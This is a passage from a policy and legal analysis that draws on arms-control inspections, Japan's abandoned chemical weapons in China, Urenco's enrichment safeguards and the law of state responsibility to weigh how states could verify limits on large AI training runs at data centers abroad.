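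Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to the factory. After five days of talks they agreed on technical steps that met the Soviet concerns and let the machine start work. In December 1989 the two powers signed a longer agreement on equipment and procedures, which their joint commission in Geneva had worked out. The basing countries were not part of that commission, but any of them with a complaint could demand a meeting with the United States within five days.

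Inspections in Western Europe went smoothly, which is good evidence that three governments can manage them on one state's territory. It was an easy test, though, because the missiles were leaving anyway and the host countries wanted them gone under the treaty. The Dutch base at Woensdrecht had never received its missiles, and Florennes was empty by the end of 1988.

### Missile bases and data centers

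The same legal arrangement would work quite well for AI computing. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, and the UAE chose not to join. The UAE could still sign an agreement with Washington on visas, flights and escorts, and exchange diplomatic notes with Beijing. Chinese inspectors could then visit Case A, the American-run site in Abu Dhabi, and the United States would be responsible for the result. The UAE would not have to accept any limit on its own AI companies.

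The host's freedom would also leave a gap. The INF Treaty covered American missiles in West Germany but not West German ones. A similar US-China agreement would not cover Case C, the locally owned site, even if it were next door to Case A and had the same chips. An American company could take a site in Abu Dhabi out of the agreement by selling it to an Emirati company. To prevent this, the United States and China would need the host either to join the agreement or to make a promise like Kohl's, preferably with inspections, which Kohl's lacked.

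Access would also be harder to arrange. The American government ran its missile bases and could order its own officers to cooperate. In Case A, Washington would need a new law to compel the operator, and it would need the UAE's help to open the building. The UAE would have to do much more than the West European hosts did, and it might also have to lift secrecy rules that stopped the staff from answering questions.

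Even the smallest INF missile was several meters long, so inspectors could ignore spaces too small to hold one, but an AI chip fits in a bag. The first 200 megawatts of the Stargate UAE project could hold about 100,000 AI chips, whereas the United States had 457 INF missiles in all of Western Europe. Inspectors could sample serial numbers instead of counting every chip, but they would still have to check rooms too small for a missile.

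Counting equipment would also be less useful for checking an AI agreement. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so one missile found after the deadline proved a breach. An AI agreement would probably let companies keep their chips and restrict only how they used them. An inspector who counted the machines in a cloud cluster could not tell from the count whether they had run a forbidden job the day before. Inspectors could take up to nine hours to travel to a missile base, but the delay did little harm because the Americans had to keep the missiles there. A cloud tenant could delete its files in far less time.

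Votkinsk is therefore a closer parallel than Greenham Common. Inspectors there used permanently installed equipment to monitor a factory that still lawfully made a product resembling the banned one. The dispute was partly about what that equipment recorded, and cloud companies would likewise worry about any device that logged their customers' work. But Votkinsk was a Soviet factory on Soviet soil. The treaty provided for permanent monitoring only there and at a plant in Utah, so no basing country ever had to accept it.

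Unlike a missile base, a rented cluster also has tenants. In Case B, the American-run site in Malaysia, Chinese inspectors might see the records of a tenant from a state that had signed none of the documents. That state could not block the visit, but its companies might stop renting there. Malaysia would have to weigh this possible loss of business against the benefit of hosting inspections. Britain faced no such loss when it allowed foreign inspectors into Greenham Common.

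The treaty's inspection rights expired in May 2001, although its ban had no end date. When the United States and Russia accused each other of violations after 2014, neither could send inspectors to investigate, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. A fixed term suited bases that were closing, but data centers will still be in use when such a term ends, so the host country's consent to inspections should last as long as the limits that inspectors check.

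## Japan's abandoned chemical weapons in China

Under the INF Treaty, the United States alone answered to Moscow for its bases in Western Europe, and the host countries promised only to help. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, makes two states responsible for chemical weapons that one state's army left behind in the other. The main case is the weapons the Japanese army left in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan and China have been clearing them since 2000, which gives a long record of how shared responsibility works between governments that distrust each other.

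### Two full duties

An abandoned chemical weapon is one that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other state's consent, according to the definition that Japan's Cabinet Office reprints in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to destroy all chemical weapons in places under its jurisdiction or control, so China must destroy those on its territory. Another paragraph of the article requires each member to destroy all the chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory, so Japan must also destroy the ones it left in China.

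According to the U.S. government's analysis, each of the two states has a separate, full legal duty, and one state's refusal to act does not reduce the other's. Similarly, when two people sign for the same loan, the bank can demand the whole sum from either, whatever they agreed between themselves.

Under the OPCW's text of Part IV(B) of the Verification Annex, the abandoning state must provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources". The territorial state, where the weapons are, must provide "appropriate cooperation", but the text does not explain what cooperation is appropriate.

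If the abandoning state has not joined the treaty or cannot be identified, the territorial state keeps its duty and may ask the OPCW and other members for help. If the territorial state has not joined, the abandoning state must still declare the weapons but generally need not destroy them.

### How Japan and China divide the work

According to *Development of the ACW projects*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, China raised the matter with Japan in 1990, seven years before the treaty took effect. On 30 July 1999 the two governments signed a memorandum that repeats the treaty's division of responsibilities and adds detail. The Japanese government's *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999) summarizes the terms. Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment and promises to obey Chinese law. On that basis China consents to Japan destroying the weapons on Chinese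 soil, where Chinese environmental standards apply in principle. The governments choose the sites and the technology together, and Japan provides any necessary compensation after an accident.

Neither government knows where all the weapons are, because the surviving records are few and fragmentary. Chinese builders often dig them up by accident. A 2016 briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office sets out what happens next. China's foreign ministry reports the find to its Japanese counterpart, which sends a team to look at it. If the weapons are Japanese, the Cabinet Office organises the excavation, X-rays the munitions to identify them and seals them in packaging. They stay in storehouses in China until a destruction plant can take them. Chinese organisations do some of this work under contract and bill Japan, which checks the accounts, according to the minutes of an August 2025 meeting of a Cabinet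 Office expert panel.

Both states have to declare what they know to the OPCW, and China has 180 days to report a new find. In practice Japan declares the weapons that the two governments have confirmed as Japanese. OPCW inspectors check the declarations and, if necessary, establish which state left the weapons. Both governments receive the inspectors. According to Japan's paper to the treaty's 2003 review conference, inspectors had made eight initial inspections of storehouses and three more during excavations. They made those three before Japan and China had declared the items, because they wanted to see the shells before workers sealed them up.

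China also invites members of the OPCW's Executive Council to see the sites. The seventh such delegation toured Jilin province from 31 August to 5 September 2026, according to *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Haerbaling and the mobile plants

The largest burial site is Haerbaling, in the mountains of Jilin. Chinese authorities in the northeast created it in the 1950s and 1960s, when they collected abandoned munitions from around the region and buried them in a remote place they had no plans to use. In 2005 Japan told the OPCW that the site held an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 items. Japanese officials have since made their own estimate of 100,000 to 200,000, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2025).

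Japan began digging at Haerbaling in November 2012 and began destroying the weapons it found there in December 2014. The plants there set off the munitions inside sealed chambers, either by wrapping them in explosive or by heating them, and then treat the gases. For weapons stored elsewhere, Japan uses mobile plants. The first started work in Nanjing in October 2010, and others have operated in Shijiazhuang, Wuhan and Harbin. The older mobile design took at least a year and a half to set up, and took six years at Harbin. A newer version needs about four months to prepare the ground and 18 days to install, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

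Japan destroyed 30,691 items in the eleven fiscal years from 2012 to 2022. In fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, it destroyed 30,758. It destroyed all but one of these at Haerbaling, where a large new plant had opened in October 2022, and the other in a mobile plant.

Japan had declared 183,133 items by the end of February 2026 and destroyed 149,378 of them, about 82%, according to the *Statement* by its ambassador to the OPCW to the Executive Council (Michii, 2026). The Cabinet Office put total spending by the end of fiscal 2025 at about 586.6 billion yen (several billion US dollars), or almost 4 million yen for every item destroyed.

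### Four deadlines

The CWC gave members ten years from 29 April 1997 to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed extensions of up to five years. Japan and China needed longer, and the Executive Council has replaced the target date four times.

| Target date | What Japan was to finish | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | All abandoned weapons | Five-year extension, approved July 2006 |
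| April 2012 | All abandoned weapons | Joint plan under a Council decision of February 2012 |
| End of 2016 | Declared weapons in storage outside Haerbaling | New joint plan, March 2017 |
| End of 2022 | Haerbaling, and weapons in storage that Japan had declared by the end of 2016 | New joint plan, October 2022 |
| End of 2027 | Haerbaling, and weapons in storage that Japan had declared by the end of 2022 | Still running |

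China counts four missed deadlines, but it is less clear whether Japan was ever in breach. In three cases, the Council approved the new arrangement before the old deadline passed. It did not do so before the 2016 deadline, but Japan had promised only its "best efforts" to finish by then if possible.

China also had a say in each destruction plan from 2012 onward. Under Part IV(B), only the territorial state, alone or together with the abandoning state, can ask the Council to change the time limit for abandoned weapons, so Japan can't get more time on its own. China could have refused to join the later plans, but the weapons would still have been in the ground and Japan would have had less reason to cooperate. China signed and got more specific commitments, such as the dates for individual cities in the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022).

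Japan still aims to finish Haerbaling in 2027, but how realistic that is depends on how many items the site holds. Japan had recovered 100,163 by March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. At the previous year's pace, it would finish digging early in 2028 if there were 150,000 items in total, and would need another seven years if there were 300,000.

Even then, some work would remain. At Liaoyuan, also in Jilin, two underground tanks hold 74 tonnes of chemical agent that was mixed with lime in the early 1970s. Under the 2022 plan, Japan is to start work there in early 2026 and finish "as early as possible". For sites such as Jiamusi, where some of the weapons are at the bottom of a river, Japan commits only to producing a medium- to long-term plan. More weapons will also continue to be found.

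### Whose fault the delay is

Chinese ambassador Shen Bo told the Executive Council in March that the root cause was an improper view of history, weak commitment and too few resources on Japan's part (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo*). He said China had made an "enormous" concession by letting Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese territory, presumably because Japan could otherwise have had to remove them. In July the Chinese foreign ministry also demanded usable information about burial sites (Global Times, *FM urges Japan to fully eliminate hazards of abandoned chemical weapons*).

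In late November, China made its complaint more pointed at the treaty's annual conference in The Hague. Its delegation said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in 2026 while its defence budget kept rising, and that it might miss the 2027 date too (Global Times, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman repeated the criticism in Beijing the next day (Sputnik, *China Urges Japan to Speed Up Removal of WWII-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

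Japan says the work is hard and that it has spent heavily on it. In his *Statement*, its previous ambassador, Minami (2025), cited "utmost efforts" and enormous human and financial resources, and thanked China for a constructive partnership. Many of the shells have corroded, deformed or leaked, and they can still explode. Shells of different calibres are mixed together, and some of the agents contain arsenic, which a destruction plant has to capture. In its 2003 paper, Japan argued that the rules should be more flexible than for ordinary stockpiles, because nobody could set detailed deadlines for undiscovered weapons and the weapons were very unlikely ever to be used. Work at Haerbaling also stopped for a year during the COVID-19 pandemic.

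Both accounts are partly right. Corrosion and missing records explain why the first years were slow, and China reburied some of the weapons itself, so Japan is not the only country with information about where they are. But output rose more than fivefold within three years of the large plant's opening in 2022, although the shells were no easier to handle. This suggests that capacity was the main limit by then, and Part IV(B) requires Japan to provide it. China was probably responsible for some of the delay in adding capacity, since the two governments have to agree on sites and technology, but the published record does not show how much.

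Chinese officials rarely mention that China has a duty of its own. On the American reading, Japan's slowness would not excuse China, which would have to destroy the weapons itself if Japan stopped. No government seems to have pressed China on this. Part IV(B) gives Japan the larger share, and few states would want to tell a country that was invaded to destroy the weapons the invader left behind.

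### Two duties over one data center

Because Japan and China both have duties regarding the weapons, Japan cannot argue that they are China's problem because they are on Chinese soil, and China cannot refuse entry to Japanese crews on the ground that the weapons are Japanese. If an AI agreement gave the host state and the home state a full duty each in Case A, the US-run site in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could not use the fact that the usage logs were in Seattle as an excuse, and the United States could not use the fact that the building was in Abu Dhabi.

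Sharing the duty has not made either state act quickly. Each is responsible for the whole job, but China waits for Japan's money and engineers, and the Council mostly receives reports. At its March 2026 session, it noted a report from the Director-General and heard a briefing from Japan (OPCW 2026). The annex gives the two states 180 days just to submit a joint plan. A three-month AI training run would be over by then, so a similar duty for AI computing would need deadlines of hours or days for preserving logs and admitting inspectors, and some consequence for missing them.

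The comparison is weak in other ways. Japan's army made these weapons and left them without permission, so it is easy to say who should pay. The UAE invited its American operators in and profits from them, and a private company, not the US government, runs the machines. The Chinese case has no equivalent to Case B's tenant from a third state. The munitions are a finite stock that inspectors can count and plants can destroy, and a shell is still evidence after 80 years underground. A data center needs supervision for as long as it operates, and its logs can be lost within hours.

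China and Japan also both want the weapons gone, though they disagree about the pace. With a forbidden training run, the host state might want the rental income, and the home state might want the model. Giving each state a full duty would then achieve little, because neither would have any interest in holding the other to it, and the other members would have to apply the pressure.

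## Safeguards at uranium enrichment plants owned by several states

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company with owners in three countries, is probably the closest nuclear precedent for an AI campus with owners from several countries. Only the state where a plant stands is responsible to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for that plant. This is simpler than the arrangement for the chemical shells Japan left in China, which both countries have a duty to destroy. Urenco's partners also had to decide how much access to give inspectors to halls of secret machinery.

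Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and uranium bombs depend on, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Plants pass the gas through long chains of these machines, called *cascades*. The same machines can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material, so a good centrifuge design is a military secret as well as a commercial one.

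### One company and three governments

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970, to develop the centrifuge together. Urenco now has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. It opened a fourth in New Mexico in 2010, and by the end of 2012 it had nearly 30% of the world market, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013). The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON share the rest (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026).

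The treaty, the *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK government, 1971), gives a committee of the three governments authority over the company. The committee approves the sites of major plants, settles questions about safeguards, and decides whether equipment or technology may leave the three countries. It can also give the company binding directives. All its decisions must be unanimous, so the Dutch government alone could stop Urenco from selling centrifuges to a fourth country.

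The governments also promised that their collaboration would not help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get nuclear weapons, and that the joint company would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. After the first ten years, any of them could withdraw with a year's notice, but the rules on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy would stay in force until the governments arranged to continue them in another form. This arrangement is a better model for an AI agreement than the INF Treaty, whose inspection rights expired.

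### Who answers for each plant

The treaty did not create a special inspectorate for Urenco. Each plant comes under the safeguards that apply in the country where it stands:

| Plant | State that answers to the IAEA | Regional inspector | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo | Netherlands | Euratom | Required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| Gronau | Germany | Euratom | Required by the NPT |
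| Capenhurst | United Kingdom | Euratom until Brexit, now none | Voluntary offer |
| Eunice, New Mexico | United States | None | Voluntary offer |

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who check nuclear material across the EU. It is itself a party to the safeguards agreement that covers Germany and the Netherlands, Euratom's *Agreement in implementation of Article III (1) and (4) of the Treaty* (1978). The plant operator, Urenco, reports its uranium to Euratom, which passes the accounts to the IAEA, and both can send inspectors. Urenco has to keep the records and admit inspectors, but it has no safeguards agreement of its own with the IAEA.

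The NPT's safeguards clause covers activities under a state's control anywhere, but the Urenco partners have not treated part-ownership of a plant abroad as control. A government with a third of the shares and a veto on the committee arguably does have some control over every Urenco plant. If the partners had applied the clause that way, the Netherlands would have to accept IAEA safeguards at Capenhurst, in Britain, where Britain accepts inspections only voluntarily. Their practice is fairly good evidence that part-ownership does not amount to control, although they never had to face the harder case of a plant in a country with no safeguards.

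As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain had no duty under the NPT to accept inspections. According to *IAEA safeguards*, from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain and the other four nuclear-weapon states offered to accept them to ease worries that safeguards would put the nuclear industries of non-nuclear-weapon states at a commercial disadvantage. The first British agreement took effect in August 1978 and included Euratom as a third party, according to *BREXATOM* (2019).

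After Brexit, a new agreement between Britain and the IAEA replaced the earlier one, and the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took over Euratom's work. Its inspectors checked part of Capenhurst's system for keeping track of nuclear material in April 2026 and rated it "green" (ONR, *Capenhurst Works (UUK)*, 2026). The IAEA chooses which of the facilities on Britain's list to inspect. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* counts 31 IAEA inspections at four facilities on two sites.

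The Treaty of Almelo already allowed for this arrangement. It was written before Britain joined Euratom, so it provided for British national measures. But Capenhurst has lost an independent check, because Euratom's inspectors answered to a regional body and the regulator that replaced them belongs to a state that owns a third of the company.

### Britain's request for submarine fuel

In June 2026 the British government formally asked Urenco to help it produce reactor fuel for defence purposes again. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) reports that Britain's submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty governing Urenco bans enriching uranium for bombs but not for submarine fuel. The panel, a group of independent nuclear experts, expects Britain to build a separate plant outside Urenco, since the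 treaty bars the partner states only from *commercial* enrichment outside the company.

The partners' main remaining way to stop British military use would be through company votes. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges, so the Dutch, German or French side could vote against supplying them. The Dutch government has told its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate and that Britain reserved the right to military use when the partners set up the company. The panel could not tell whether anyone recorded that reservation at the time.

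Mareike Hermeier, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, argues that the treaty's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto, the German daily taz reports in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*. Her argument would be good if Urenco wanted to build the plant, but the committee has no clear power over a plant that the British state builds for itself. Article IV may help Germany more, because it forbids each partner to use information it received under the treaty for anything outside the collaboration unless the partners agree otherwise.

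### The dispute over the centrifuge halls

The IAEA had a right to inspect the Almelo enrichment plant before anyone had agreed what its inspectors could see there. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a training interview from the US government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that the plant refused to let an inspector in. He says inspectors who stayed outside could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it to higher levels.

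Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia all had an interest in centrifuges, and they set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle how to safeguard centrifuge plants. The IAEA and Euratom also took part. Operators wanted to protect their designs, which an inspector might learn by walking among the machines.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) sets out the American analysis for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. Measuring the uranium that officially enters and leaves a plant would not be enough, because an operator could bring undeclared uranium into a centrifuge hall, change the pipes between centrifuges, and collect highly enriched uranium at a hidden outlet. Finding the extra pipes or the enriched material would require access to the hall.

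They considered several ways to limit what an inspector saw:

- The IAEA could install its own radiation monitors in the hall and return only to service them.
- Plant staff could service the monitors by swapping sealed parts, while inspectors checked the signals from another room.
- Staff could carry sealed instruments through the hall while inspectors waited outside and tracked where the instruments were.

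The last option was the hardest technically, and the researchers doubted that it was practicable. They considered these substitutes only for radiation measurements, since someone still had to look at the pipes. They narrowed 290 combinations of equipment, access and purpose to ten strategies worth studying in detail.

The project settled on limited unannounced access, which let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls without warning a limited number of times a year. The lack of warning made it risky for an operator to change the pipes between visits, and the limit on visits reduced how much inspectors could learn about the machines.

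Joint ownership made it harder to reach this compromise. In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) reconstructed the talks from British, German and American government documents. Disagreements had already delayed a standard approach for more than a decade, and in the project's first year the three Urenco governments struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for Almelo. Walker concludes that the partnership may have slowed the talks, but that its value in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and the access agreed in the project outweighed the delay. His documents are stronger evidence for the delay than for the benefit, because nobody can observe what the Netherlands would have done with its own centrifuge programme.

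### What A. Q. Khan took

The committee and the inspectors could not protect the partners' designs from the partners' own workers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in May 1972. Within a week he had visited the Almelo plant with his employers' consent but without clearance (Laufer, 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Security there was so relaxed that the centrifuge building contained a snack shop (The Christian Science Monitor, *The spread of nuclear know-how*).

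In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had them unsupervised for 16 days. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, using machines adapted from one of the German designs. Khan's network later supplied Iran and Libya. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

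Safeguards track uranium, so even perfect inspections would not have detected Khan's theft of drawings. The partnership also gave him more to steal, because a German design would not have reached a Dutch office without it.

The partners may not have warned each other promptly either. In January 1980 a British member of parliament, Tam Dalyell, claimed that the Dutch had known of the security breaches for four years before telling Britain. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, did not confirm this, but said the governments were working through Urenco's joint committee to prevent a repetition (Hansard (1980)). Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. If both accounts are right, the United States knew of the breaches before Britain, one of Urenco's owners.

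### Hosting centrifuges without sharing the design

When Urenco planned a plant in the United States, its three governments wanted to keep control of the technology there. In 1990 they signed an agreement to protect information sent for the project. A second agreement, signed in Washington in 1992, allowed the plant. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), the German law that approved the second agreement, contains its text. The agreement defines classified information to include whatever the design of a centrifuge reveals, so the machines need the same protection as secret documents. The United States may use them only for peaceful, non-explosive purposes.

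The *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations*, a 2011 agreement published by the UK government in 2012, sets out the method in more detail for any further American plants with this technology. Classified information normally goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only people with security clearance and specific approval may see it, and the technology may leave the United States only to return to the countries that sent it. Either side must tell the other without delay if it loses classified information.

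Specialists often call this kind of arrangement a *black box*, because the host gets the machines' output but not the knowledge to build them. The American regulator does receive some of the secrets, however. The host is also still responsible, and under the 2011 agreement the United States must put each new plant on the list from which the IAEA can choose sites to inspect.

### How well the model fits an AI campus

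Suppose Emirati, American and Japanese investors jointly owned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, much as companies from several countries are backing Stargate UAE. On Urenco's model, the UAE would answer to inspectors for the whole campus, whatever the size of each investor's stake. The investors' governments could form a committee and require unanimous consent before the company moved chips abroad or rented large clusters to tenants from other countries. They should agree on inspectors' access before the campus opened, since the Urenco governments argued about access while the Almelo plant was running.

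The black-box arrangement would be easy to reproduce in data centers. A data center can run Nvidia chips without its owner or host state learning how to make them, and inspectors can check how many chips a job used without knowing the chip's design. The compromise on surprise visits would work less well. Changing a centrifuge plant to make weapons-grade uranium takes physical work that an inspector might notice, but a tenant can start a forbidden training run without changing any hardware. A few visits a year would therefore reveal little unless sealed instruments or protected logs covered the time between them.

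Theft of model weights would also do damage faster than Khan's theft of centrifuge designs did. Pakistan needed more than two years after his return to enrich any uranium, but someone who copied a model's weights could run the model almost at once on suitable chips. The owners of an AI campus can reduce the risk of theft more easily than Urenco's partners could, because they can share buildings, power and revenue without sharing their models.

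Euratom would be harder to replace. It already had inspectors and legal powers in the Netherlands and Germany, while neither the Gulf nor Southeast Asia has a regional body that inspects data centers. Without one, an international inspectorate would have to rely on the host state's regulator for routine checks, as the IAEA now does at Capenhurst. In Abu Dhabi, that regulator might not be independent of G42.

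Britain's submarine plan also suggests that the owners' governments should settle at the start whether the host can exclude inspectors from halls it reserves for its armed forces, as the UAE might later want to do. If the agreement let the host withdraw computing for national security reasons, as Britain can withdraw nuclear material, the host could move a forbidden training run into those halls.

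## When a state answers for its companies' conduct abroad

The Urenco agreements and the arms control treaties have their own rules on which state is responsible for a site. Where a treaty has no such rule, governments rely on the general law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has broken an international duty and what it owes as a result. Under that law, a state is seldom responsible for a private company's conduct, but it may be responsible for failing to regulate the company. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must also regulate its companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

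### When private conduct counts as the state's own

Treating an act as the act of a state is called *attribution*. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty. The Commission describes them in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) as partly codifying existing law and partly developing it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) regularly relies on them and considers many of them customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

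A state's ministries, courts and armed forces act for the state. A private company does not, except in three situations:

- The law gives the company public authority and it is using that authority, as when a private firm runs a prison (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

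State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. If a data center owned by an Emirati state fund rented chips to someone, the rental would not automatically be an act of the UAE.

The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 is the classic example of adoption. The ICJ found that the students who seized it were not at first acting for Iran, although Iran broke its own duty to protect the building. The occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to continue it.

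The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua asked the Court to hold the United States responsible for their abuses. The Court decided that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened, and that even helping to choose targets and plan operations would not be enough. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming the contras.

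In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The ICJ rejected it as a general rule in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. A claimant would therefore have to link a government to the forbidden training run itself, not just show that the government had influence over the cloud company.

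### The duty to take care

Because attribution is hard to establish, claims about private companies usually concern what the state itself failed to do. *Due diligence* is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm or breach by others. A state can satisfy it even if the harm happens.

Uruguay let the Finnish company Botnia build a pulp mill on the River Uruguay, which forms part of the border with Argentina. Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty that required both countries to prevent pollution. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance", and monitor private operators. For a project that might cause serious harm across the border, a state must assess the environmental effects before work begins and monitor them for as long as the project runs.

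In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina failed to prove to the International Court of Justice that a mill in Uruguay had broken pollution limits. The Court found that Uruguay had broken only its duties to notify and consult before authorising the mill, and refused to order it to dismantle the mill. Finland, the operator's home state, was not a party to the case. Its absence is weak evidence that home states have no duty regarding their companies' conduct abroad, because the 1975 treaty bound only Argentina and Uruguay and gave the Court no power over any other state.

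In July 2025 the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding but carries a lot of weight. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The Court replied that attribution was not the issue, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate. It said due diligence requires legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and that the rules must cover private operators "within the States' jurisdiction or control".

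The Court also made the standard depend on circumstances. It becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely or more serious. States must actively seek the information they need to judge the risk, and they are expected to use readily available technology that can reduce it. But a state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent the harm.

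Both rulings are about environmental damage, and no court has recognised a general duty to prevent dangerous AI training. The closest general rule comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". If an AI agreement gave its members a right to expect that nobody would carry out certain training runs, courts could apply due diligence much more easily, because they could measure each government's efforts against a defined limit.

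### Mining companies and their sponsors

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states that sponsor seabed mining companies must exercise due diligence over them. A company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

The American Society of International Law (2011) describes how two small Pacific states, Nauru and Tonga, tested this system. They sponsored applications by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., then asked the Authority to defer both. Nauru worried that it could not afford the damages if its company caused an accident, and in March 2010 it asked for a legal ruling on sponsors' obligations.

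*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), sets out what a state must do when it sponsors a company to mine the international seabed. The state must do its utmost to make the company obey the rules, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will. It must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for the whole contract and keep them up to date. The measures must be stricter for riskier activities. The state must also respond to plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete.

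The chamber decided that a private contract between the sponsor and the company cannot replace these laws. Other states could not enforce such a contract and would find it hard to check whether the sponsor had met its obligations. The same objection applies to the security assurances Microsoft and G42 gave the US and UAE governments in 2024, which third states can't easily check or enforce.

The chamber also refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries. It warned that a lower standard would lead companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and that sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The Authority has not fully prevented this. It accepted Tonga as the only sponsor of Tonga Offshore Mining, which belonged to Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company.

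A sponsoring state is liable for damage by its company only if the state failed in its duty and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. If a company has several sponsors, each is normally liable for the whole amount. If the sponsor met its duty and the company can't pay, some victims may get nothing, so the chamber suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

Sponsorship also cannot bind states outside the convention, and the United States has never joined it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that by then owned both the Nauruan and the Tongan contractor, applied through an American subsidiary for a US permit to mine the international seabed.

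### Private activity in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. Article VI makes each member internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Many space lawyers conclude that a private company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own, even if the state was careful. Others think the article mainly requires supervision.

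A separate 1972 convention requires states to compensate for any damage a space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. This duty applies to any state that launches the object or pays for the launch, and to any state whose territory or facility serves as the launch site.

These rules give home states a strong reason to supervise their companies abroad. In January 2018 an Indian rocket carried four satellites for Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, after the US Federal Communications Commission refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The company later agreed to pay $900,000. Although the launch took place in India, the American regulator had jurisdiction over an American company that needed its licences.

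The treaty does not define "national activities" or say which state is the appropriate one, so it is unclear which state answers for a subsidiary. Under American launch law, a company incorporated in the United States needs an American licence to launch from anywhere. A foreign company that Americans control needs one to launch from another country's territory only if the two governments have agreed that the United States has jurisdiction.

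### The dispute over subsidiaries

Home states are generally allowed to regulate the foreign business of their own companies. Whether they have to is disputed, and most of the argument has been about human rights.

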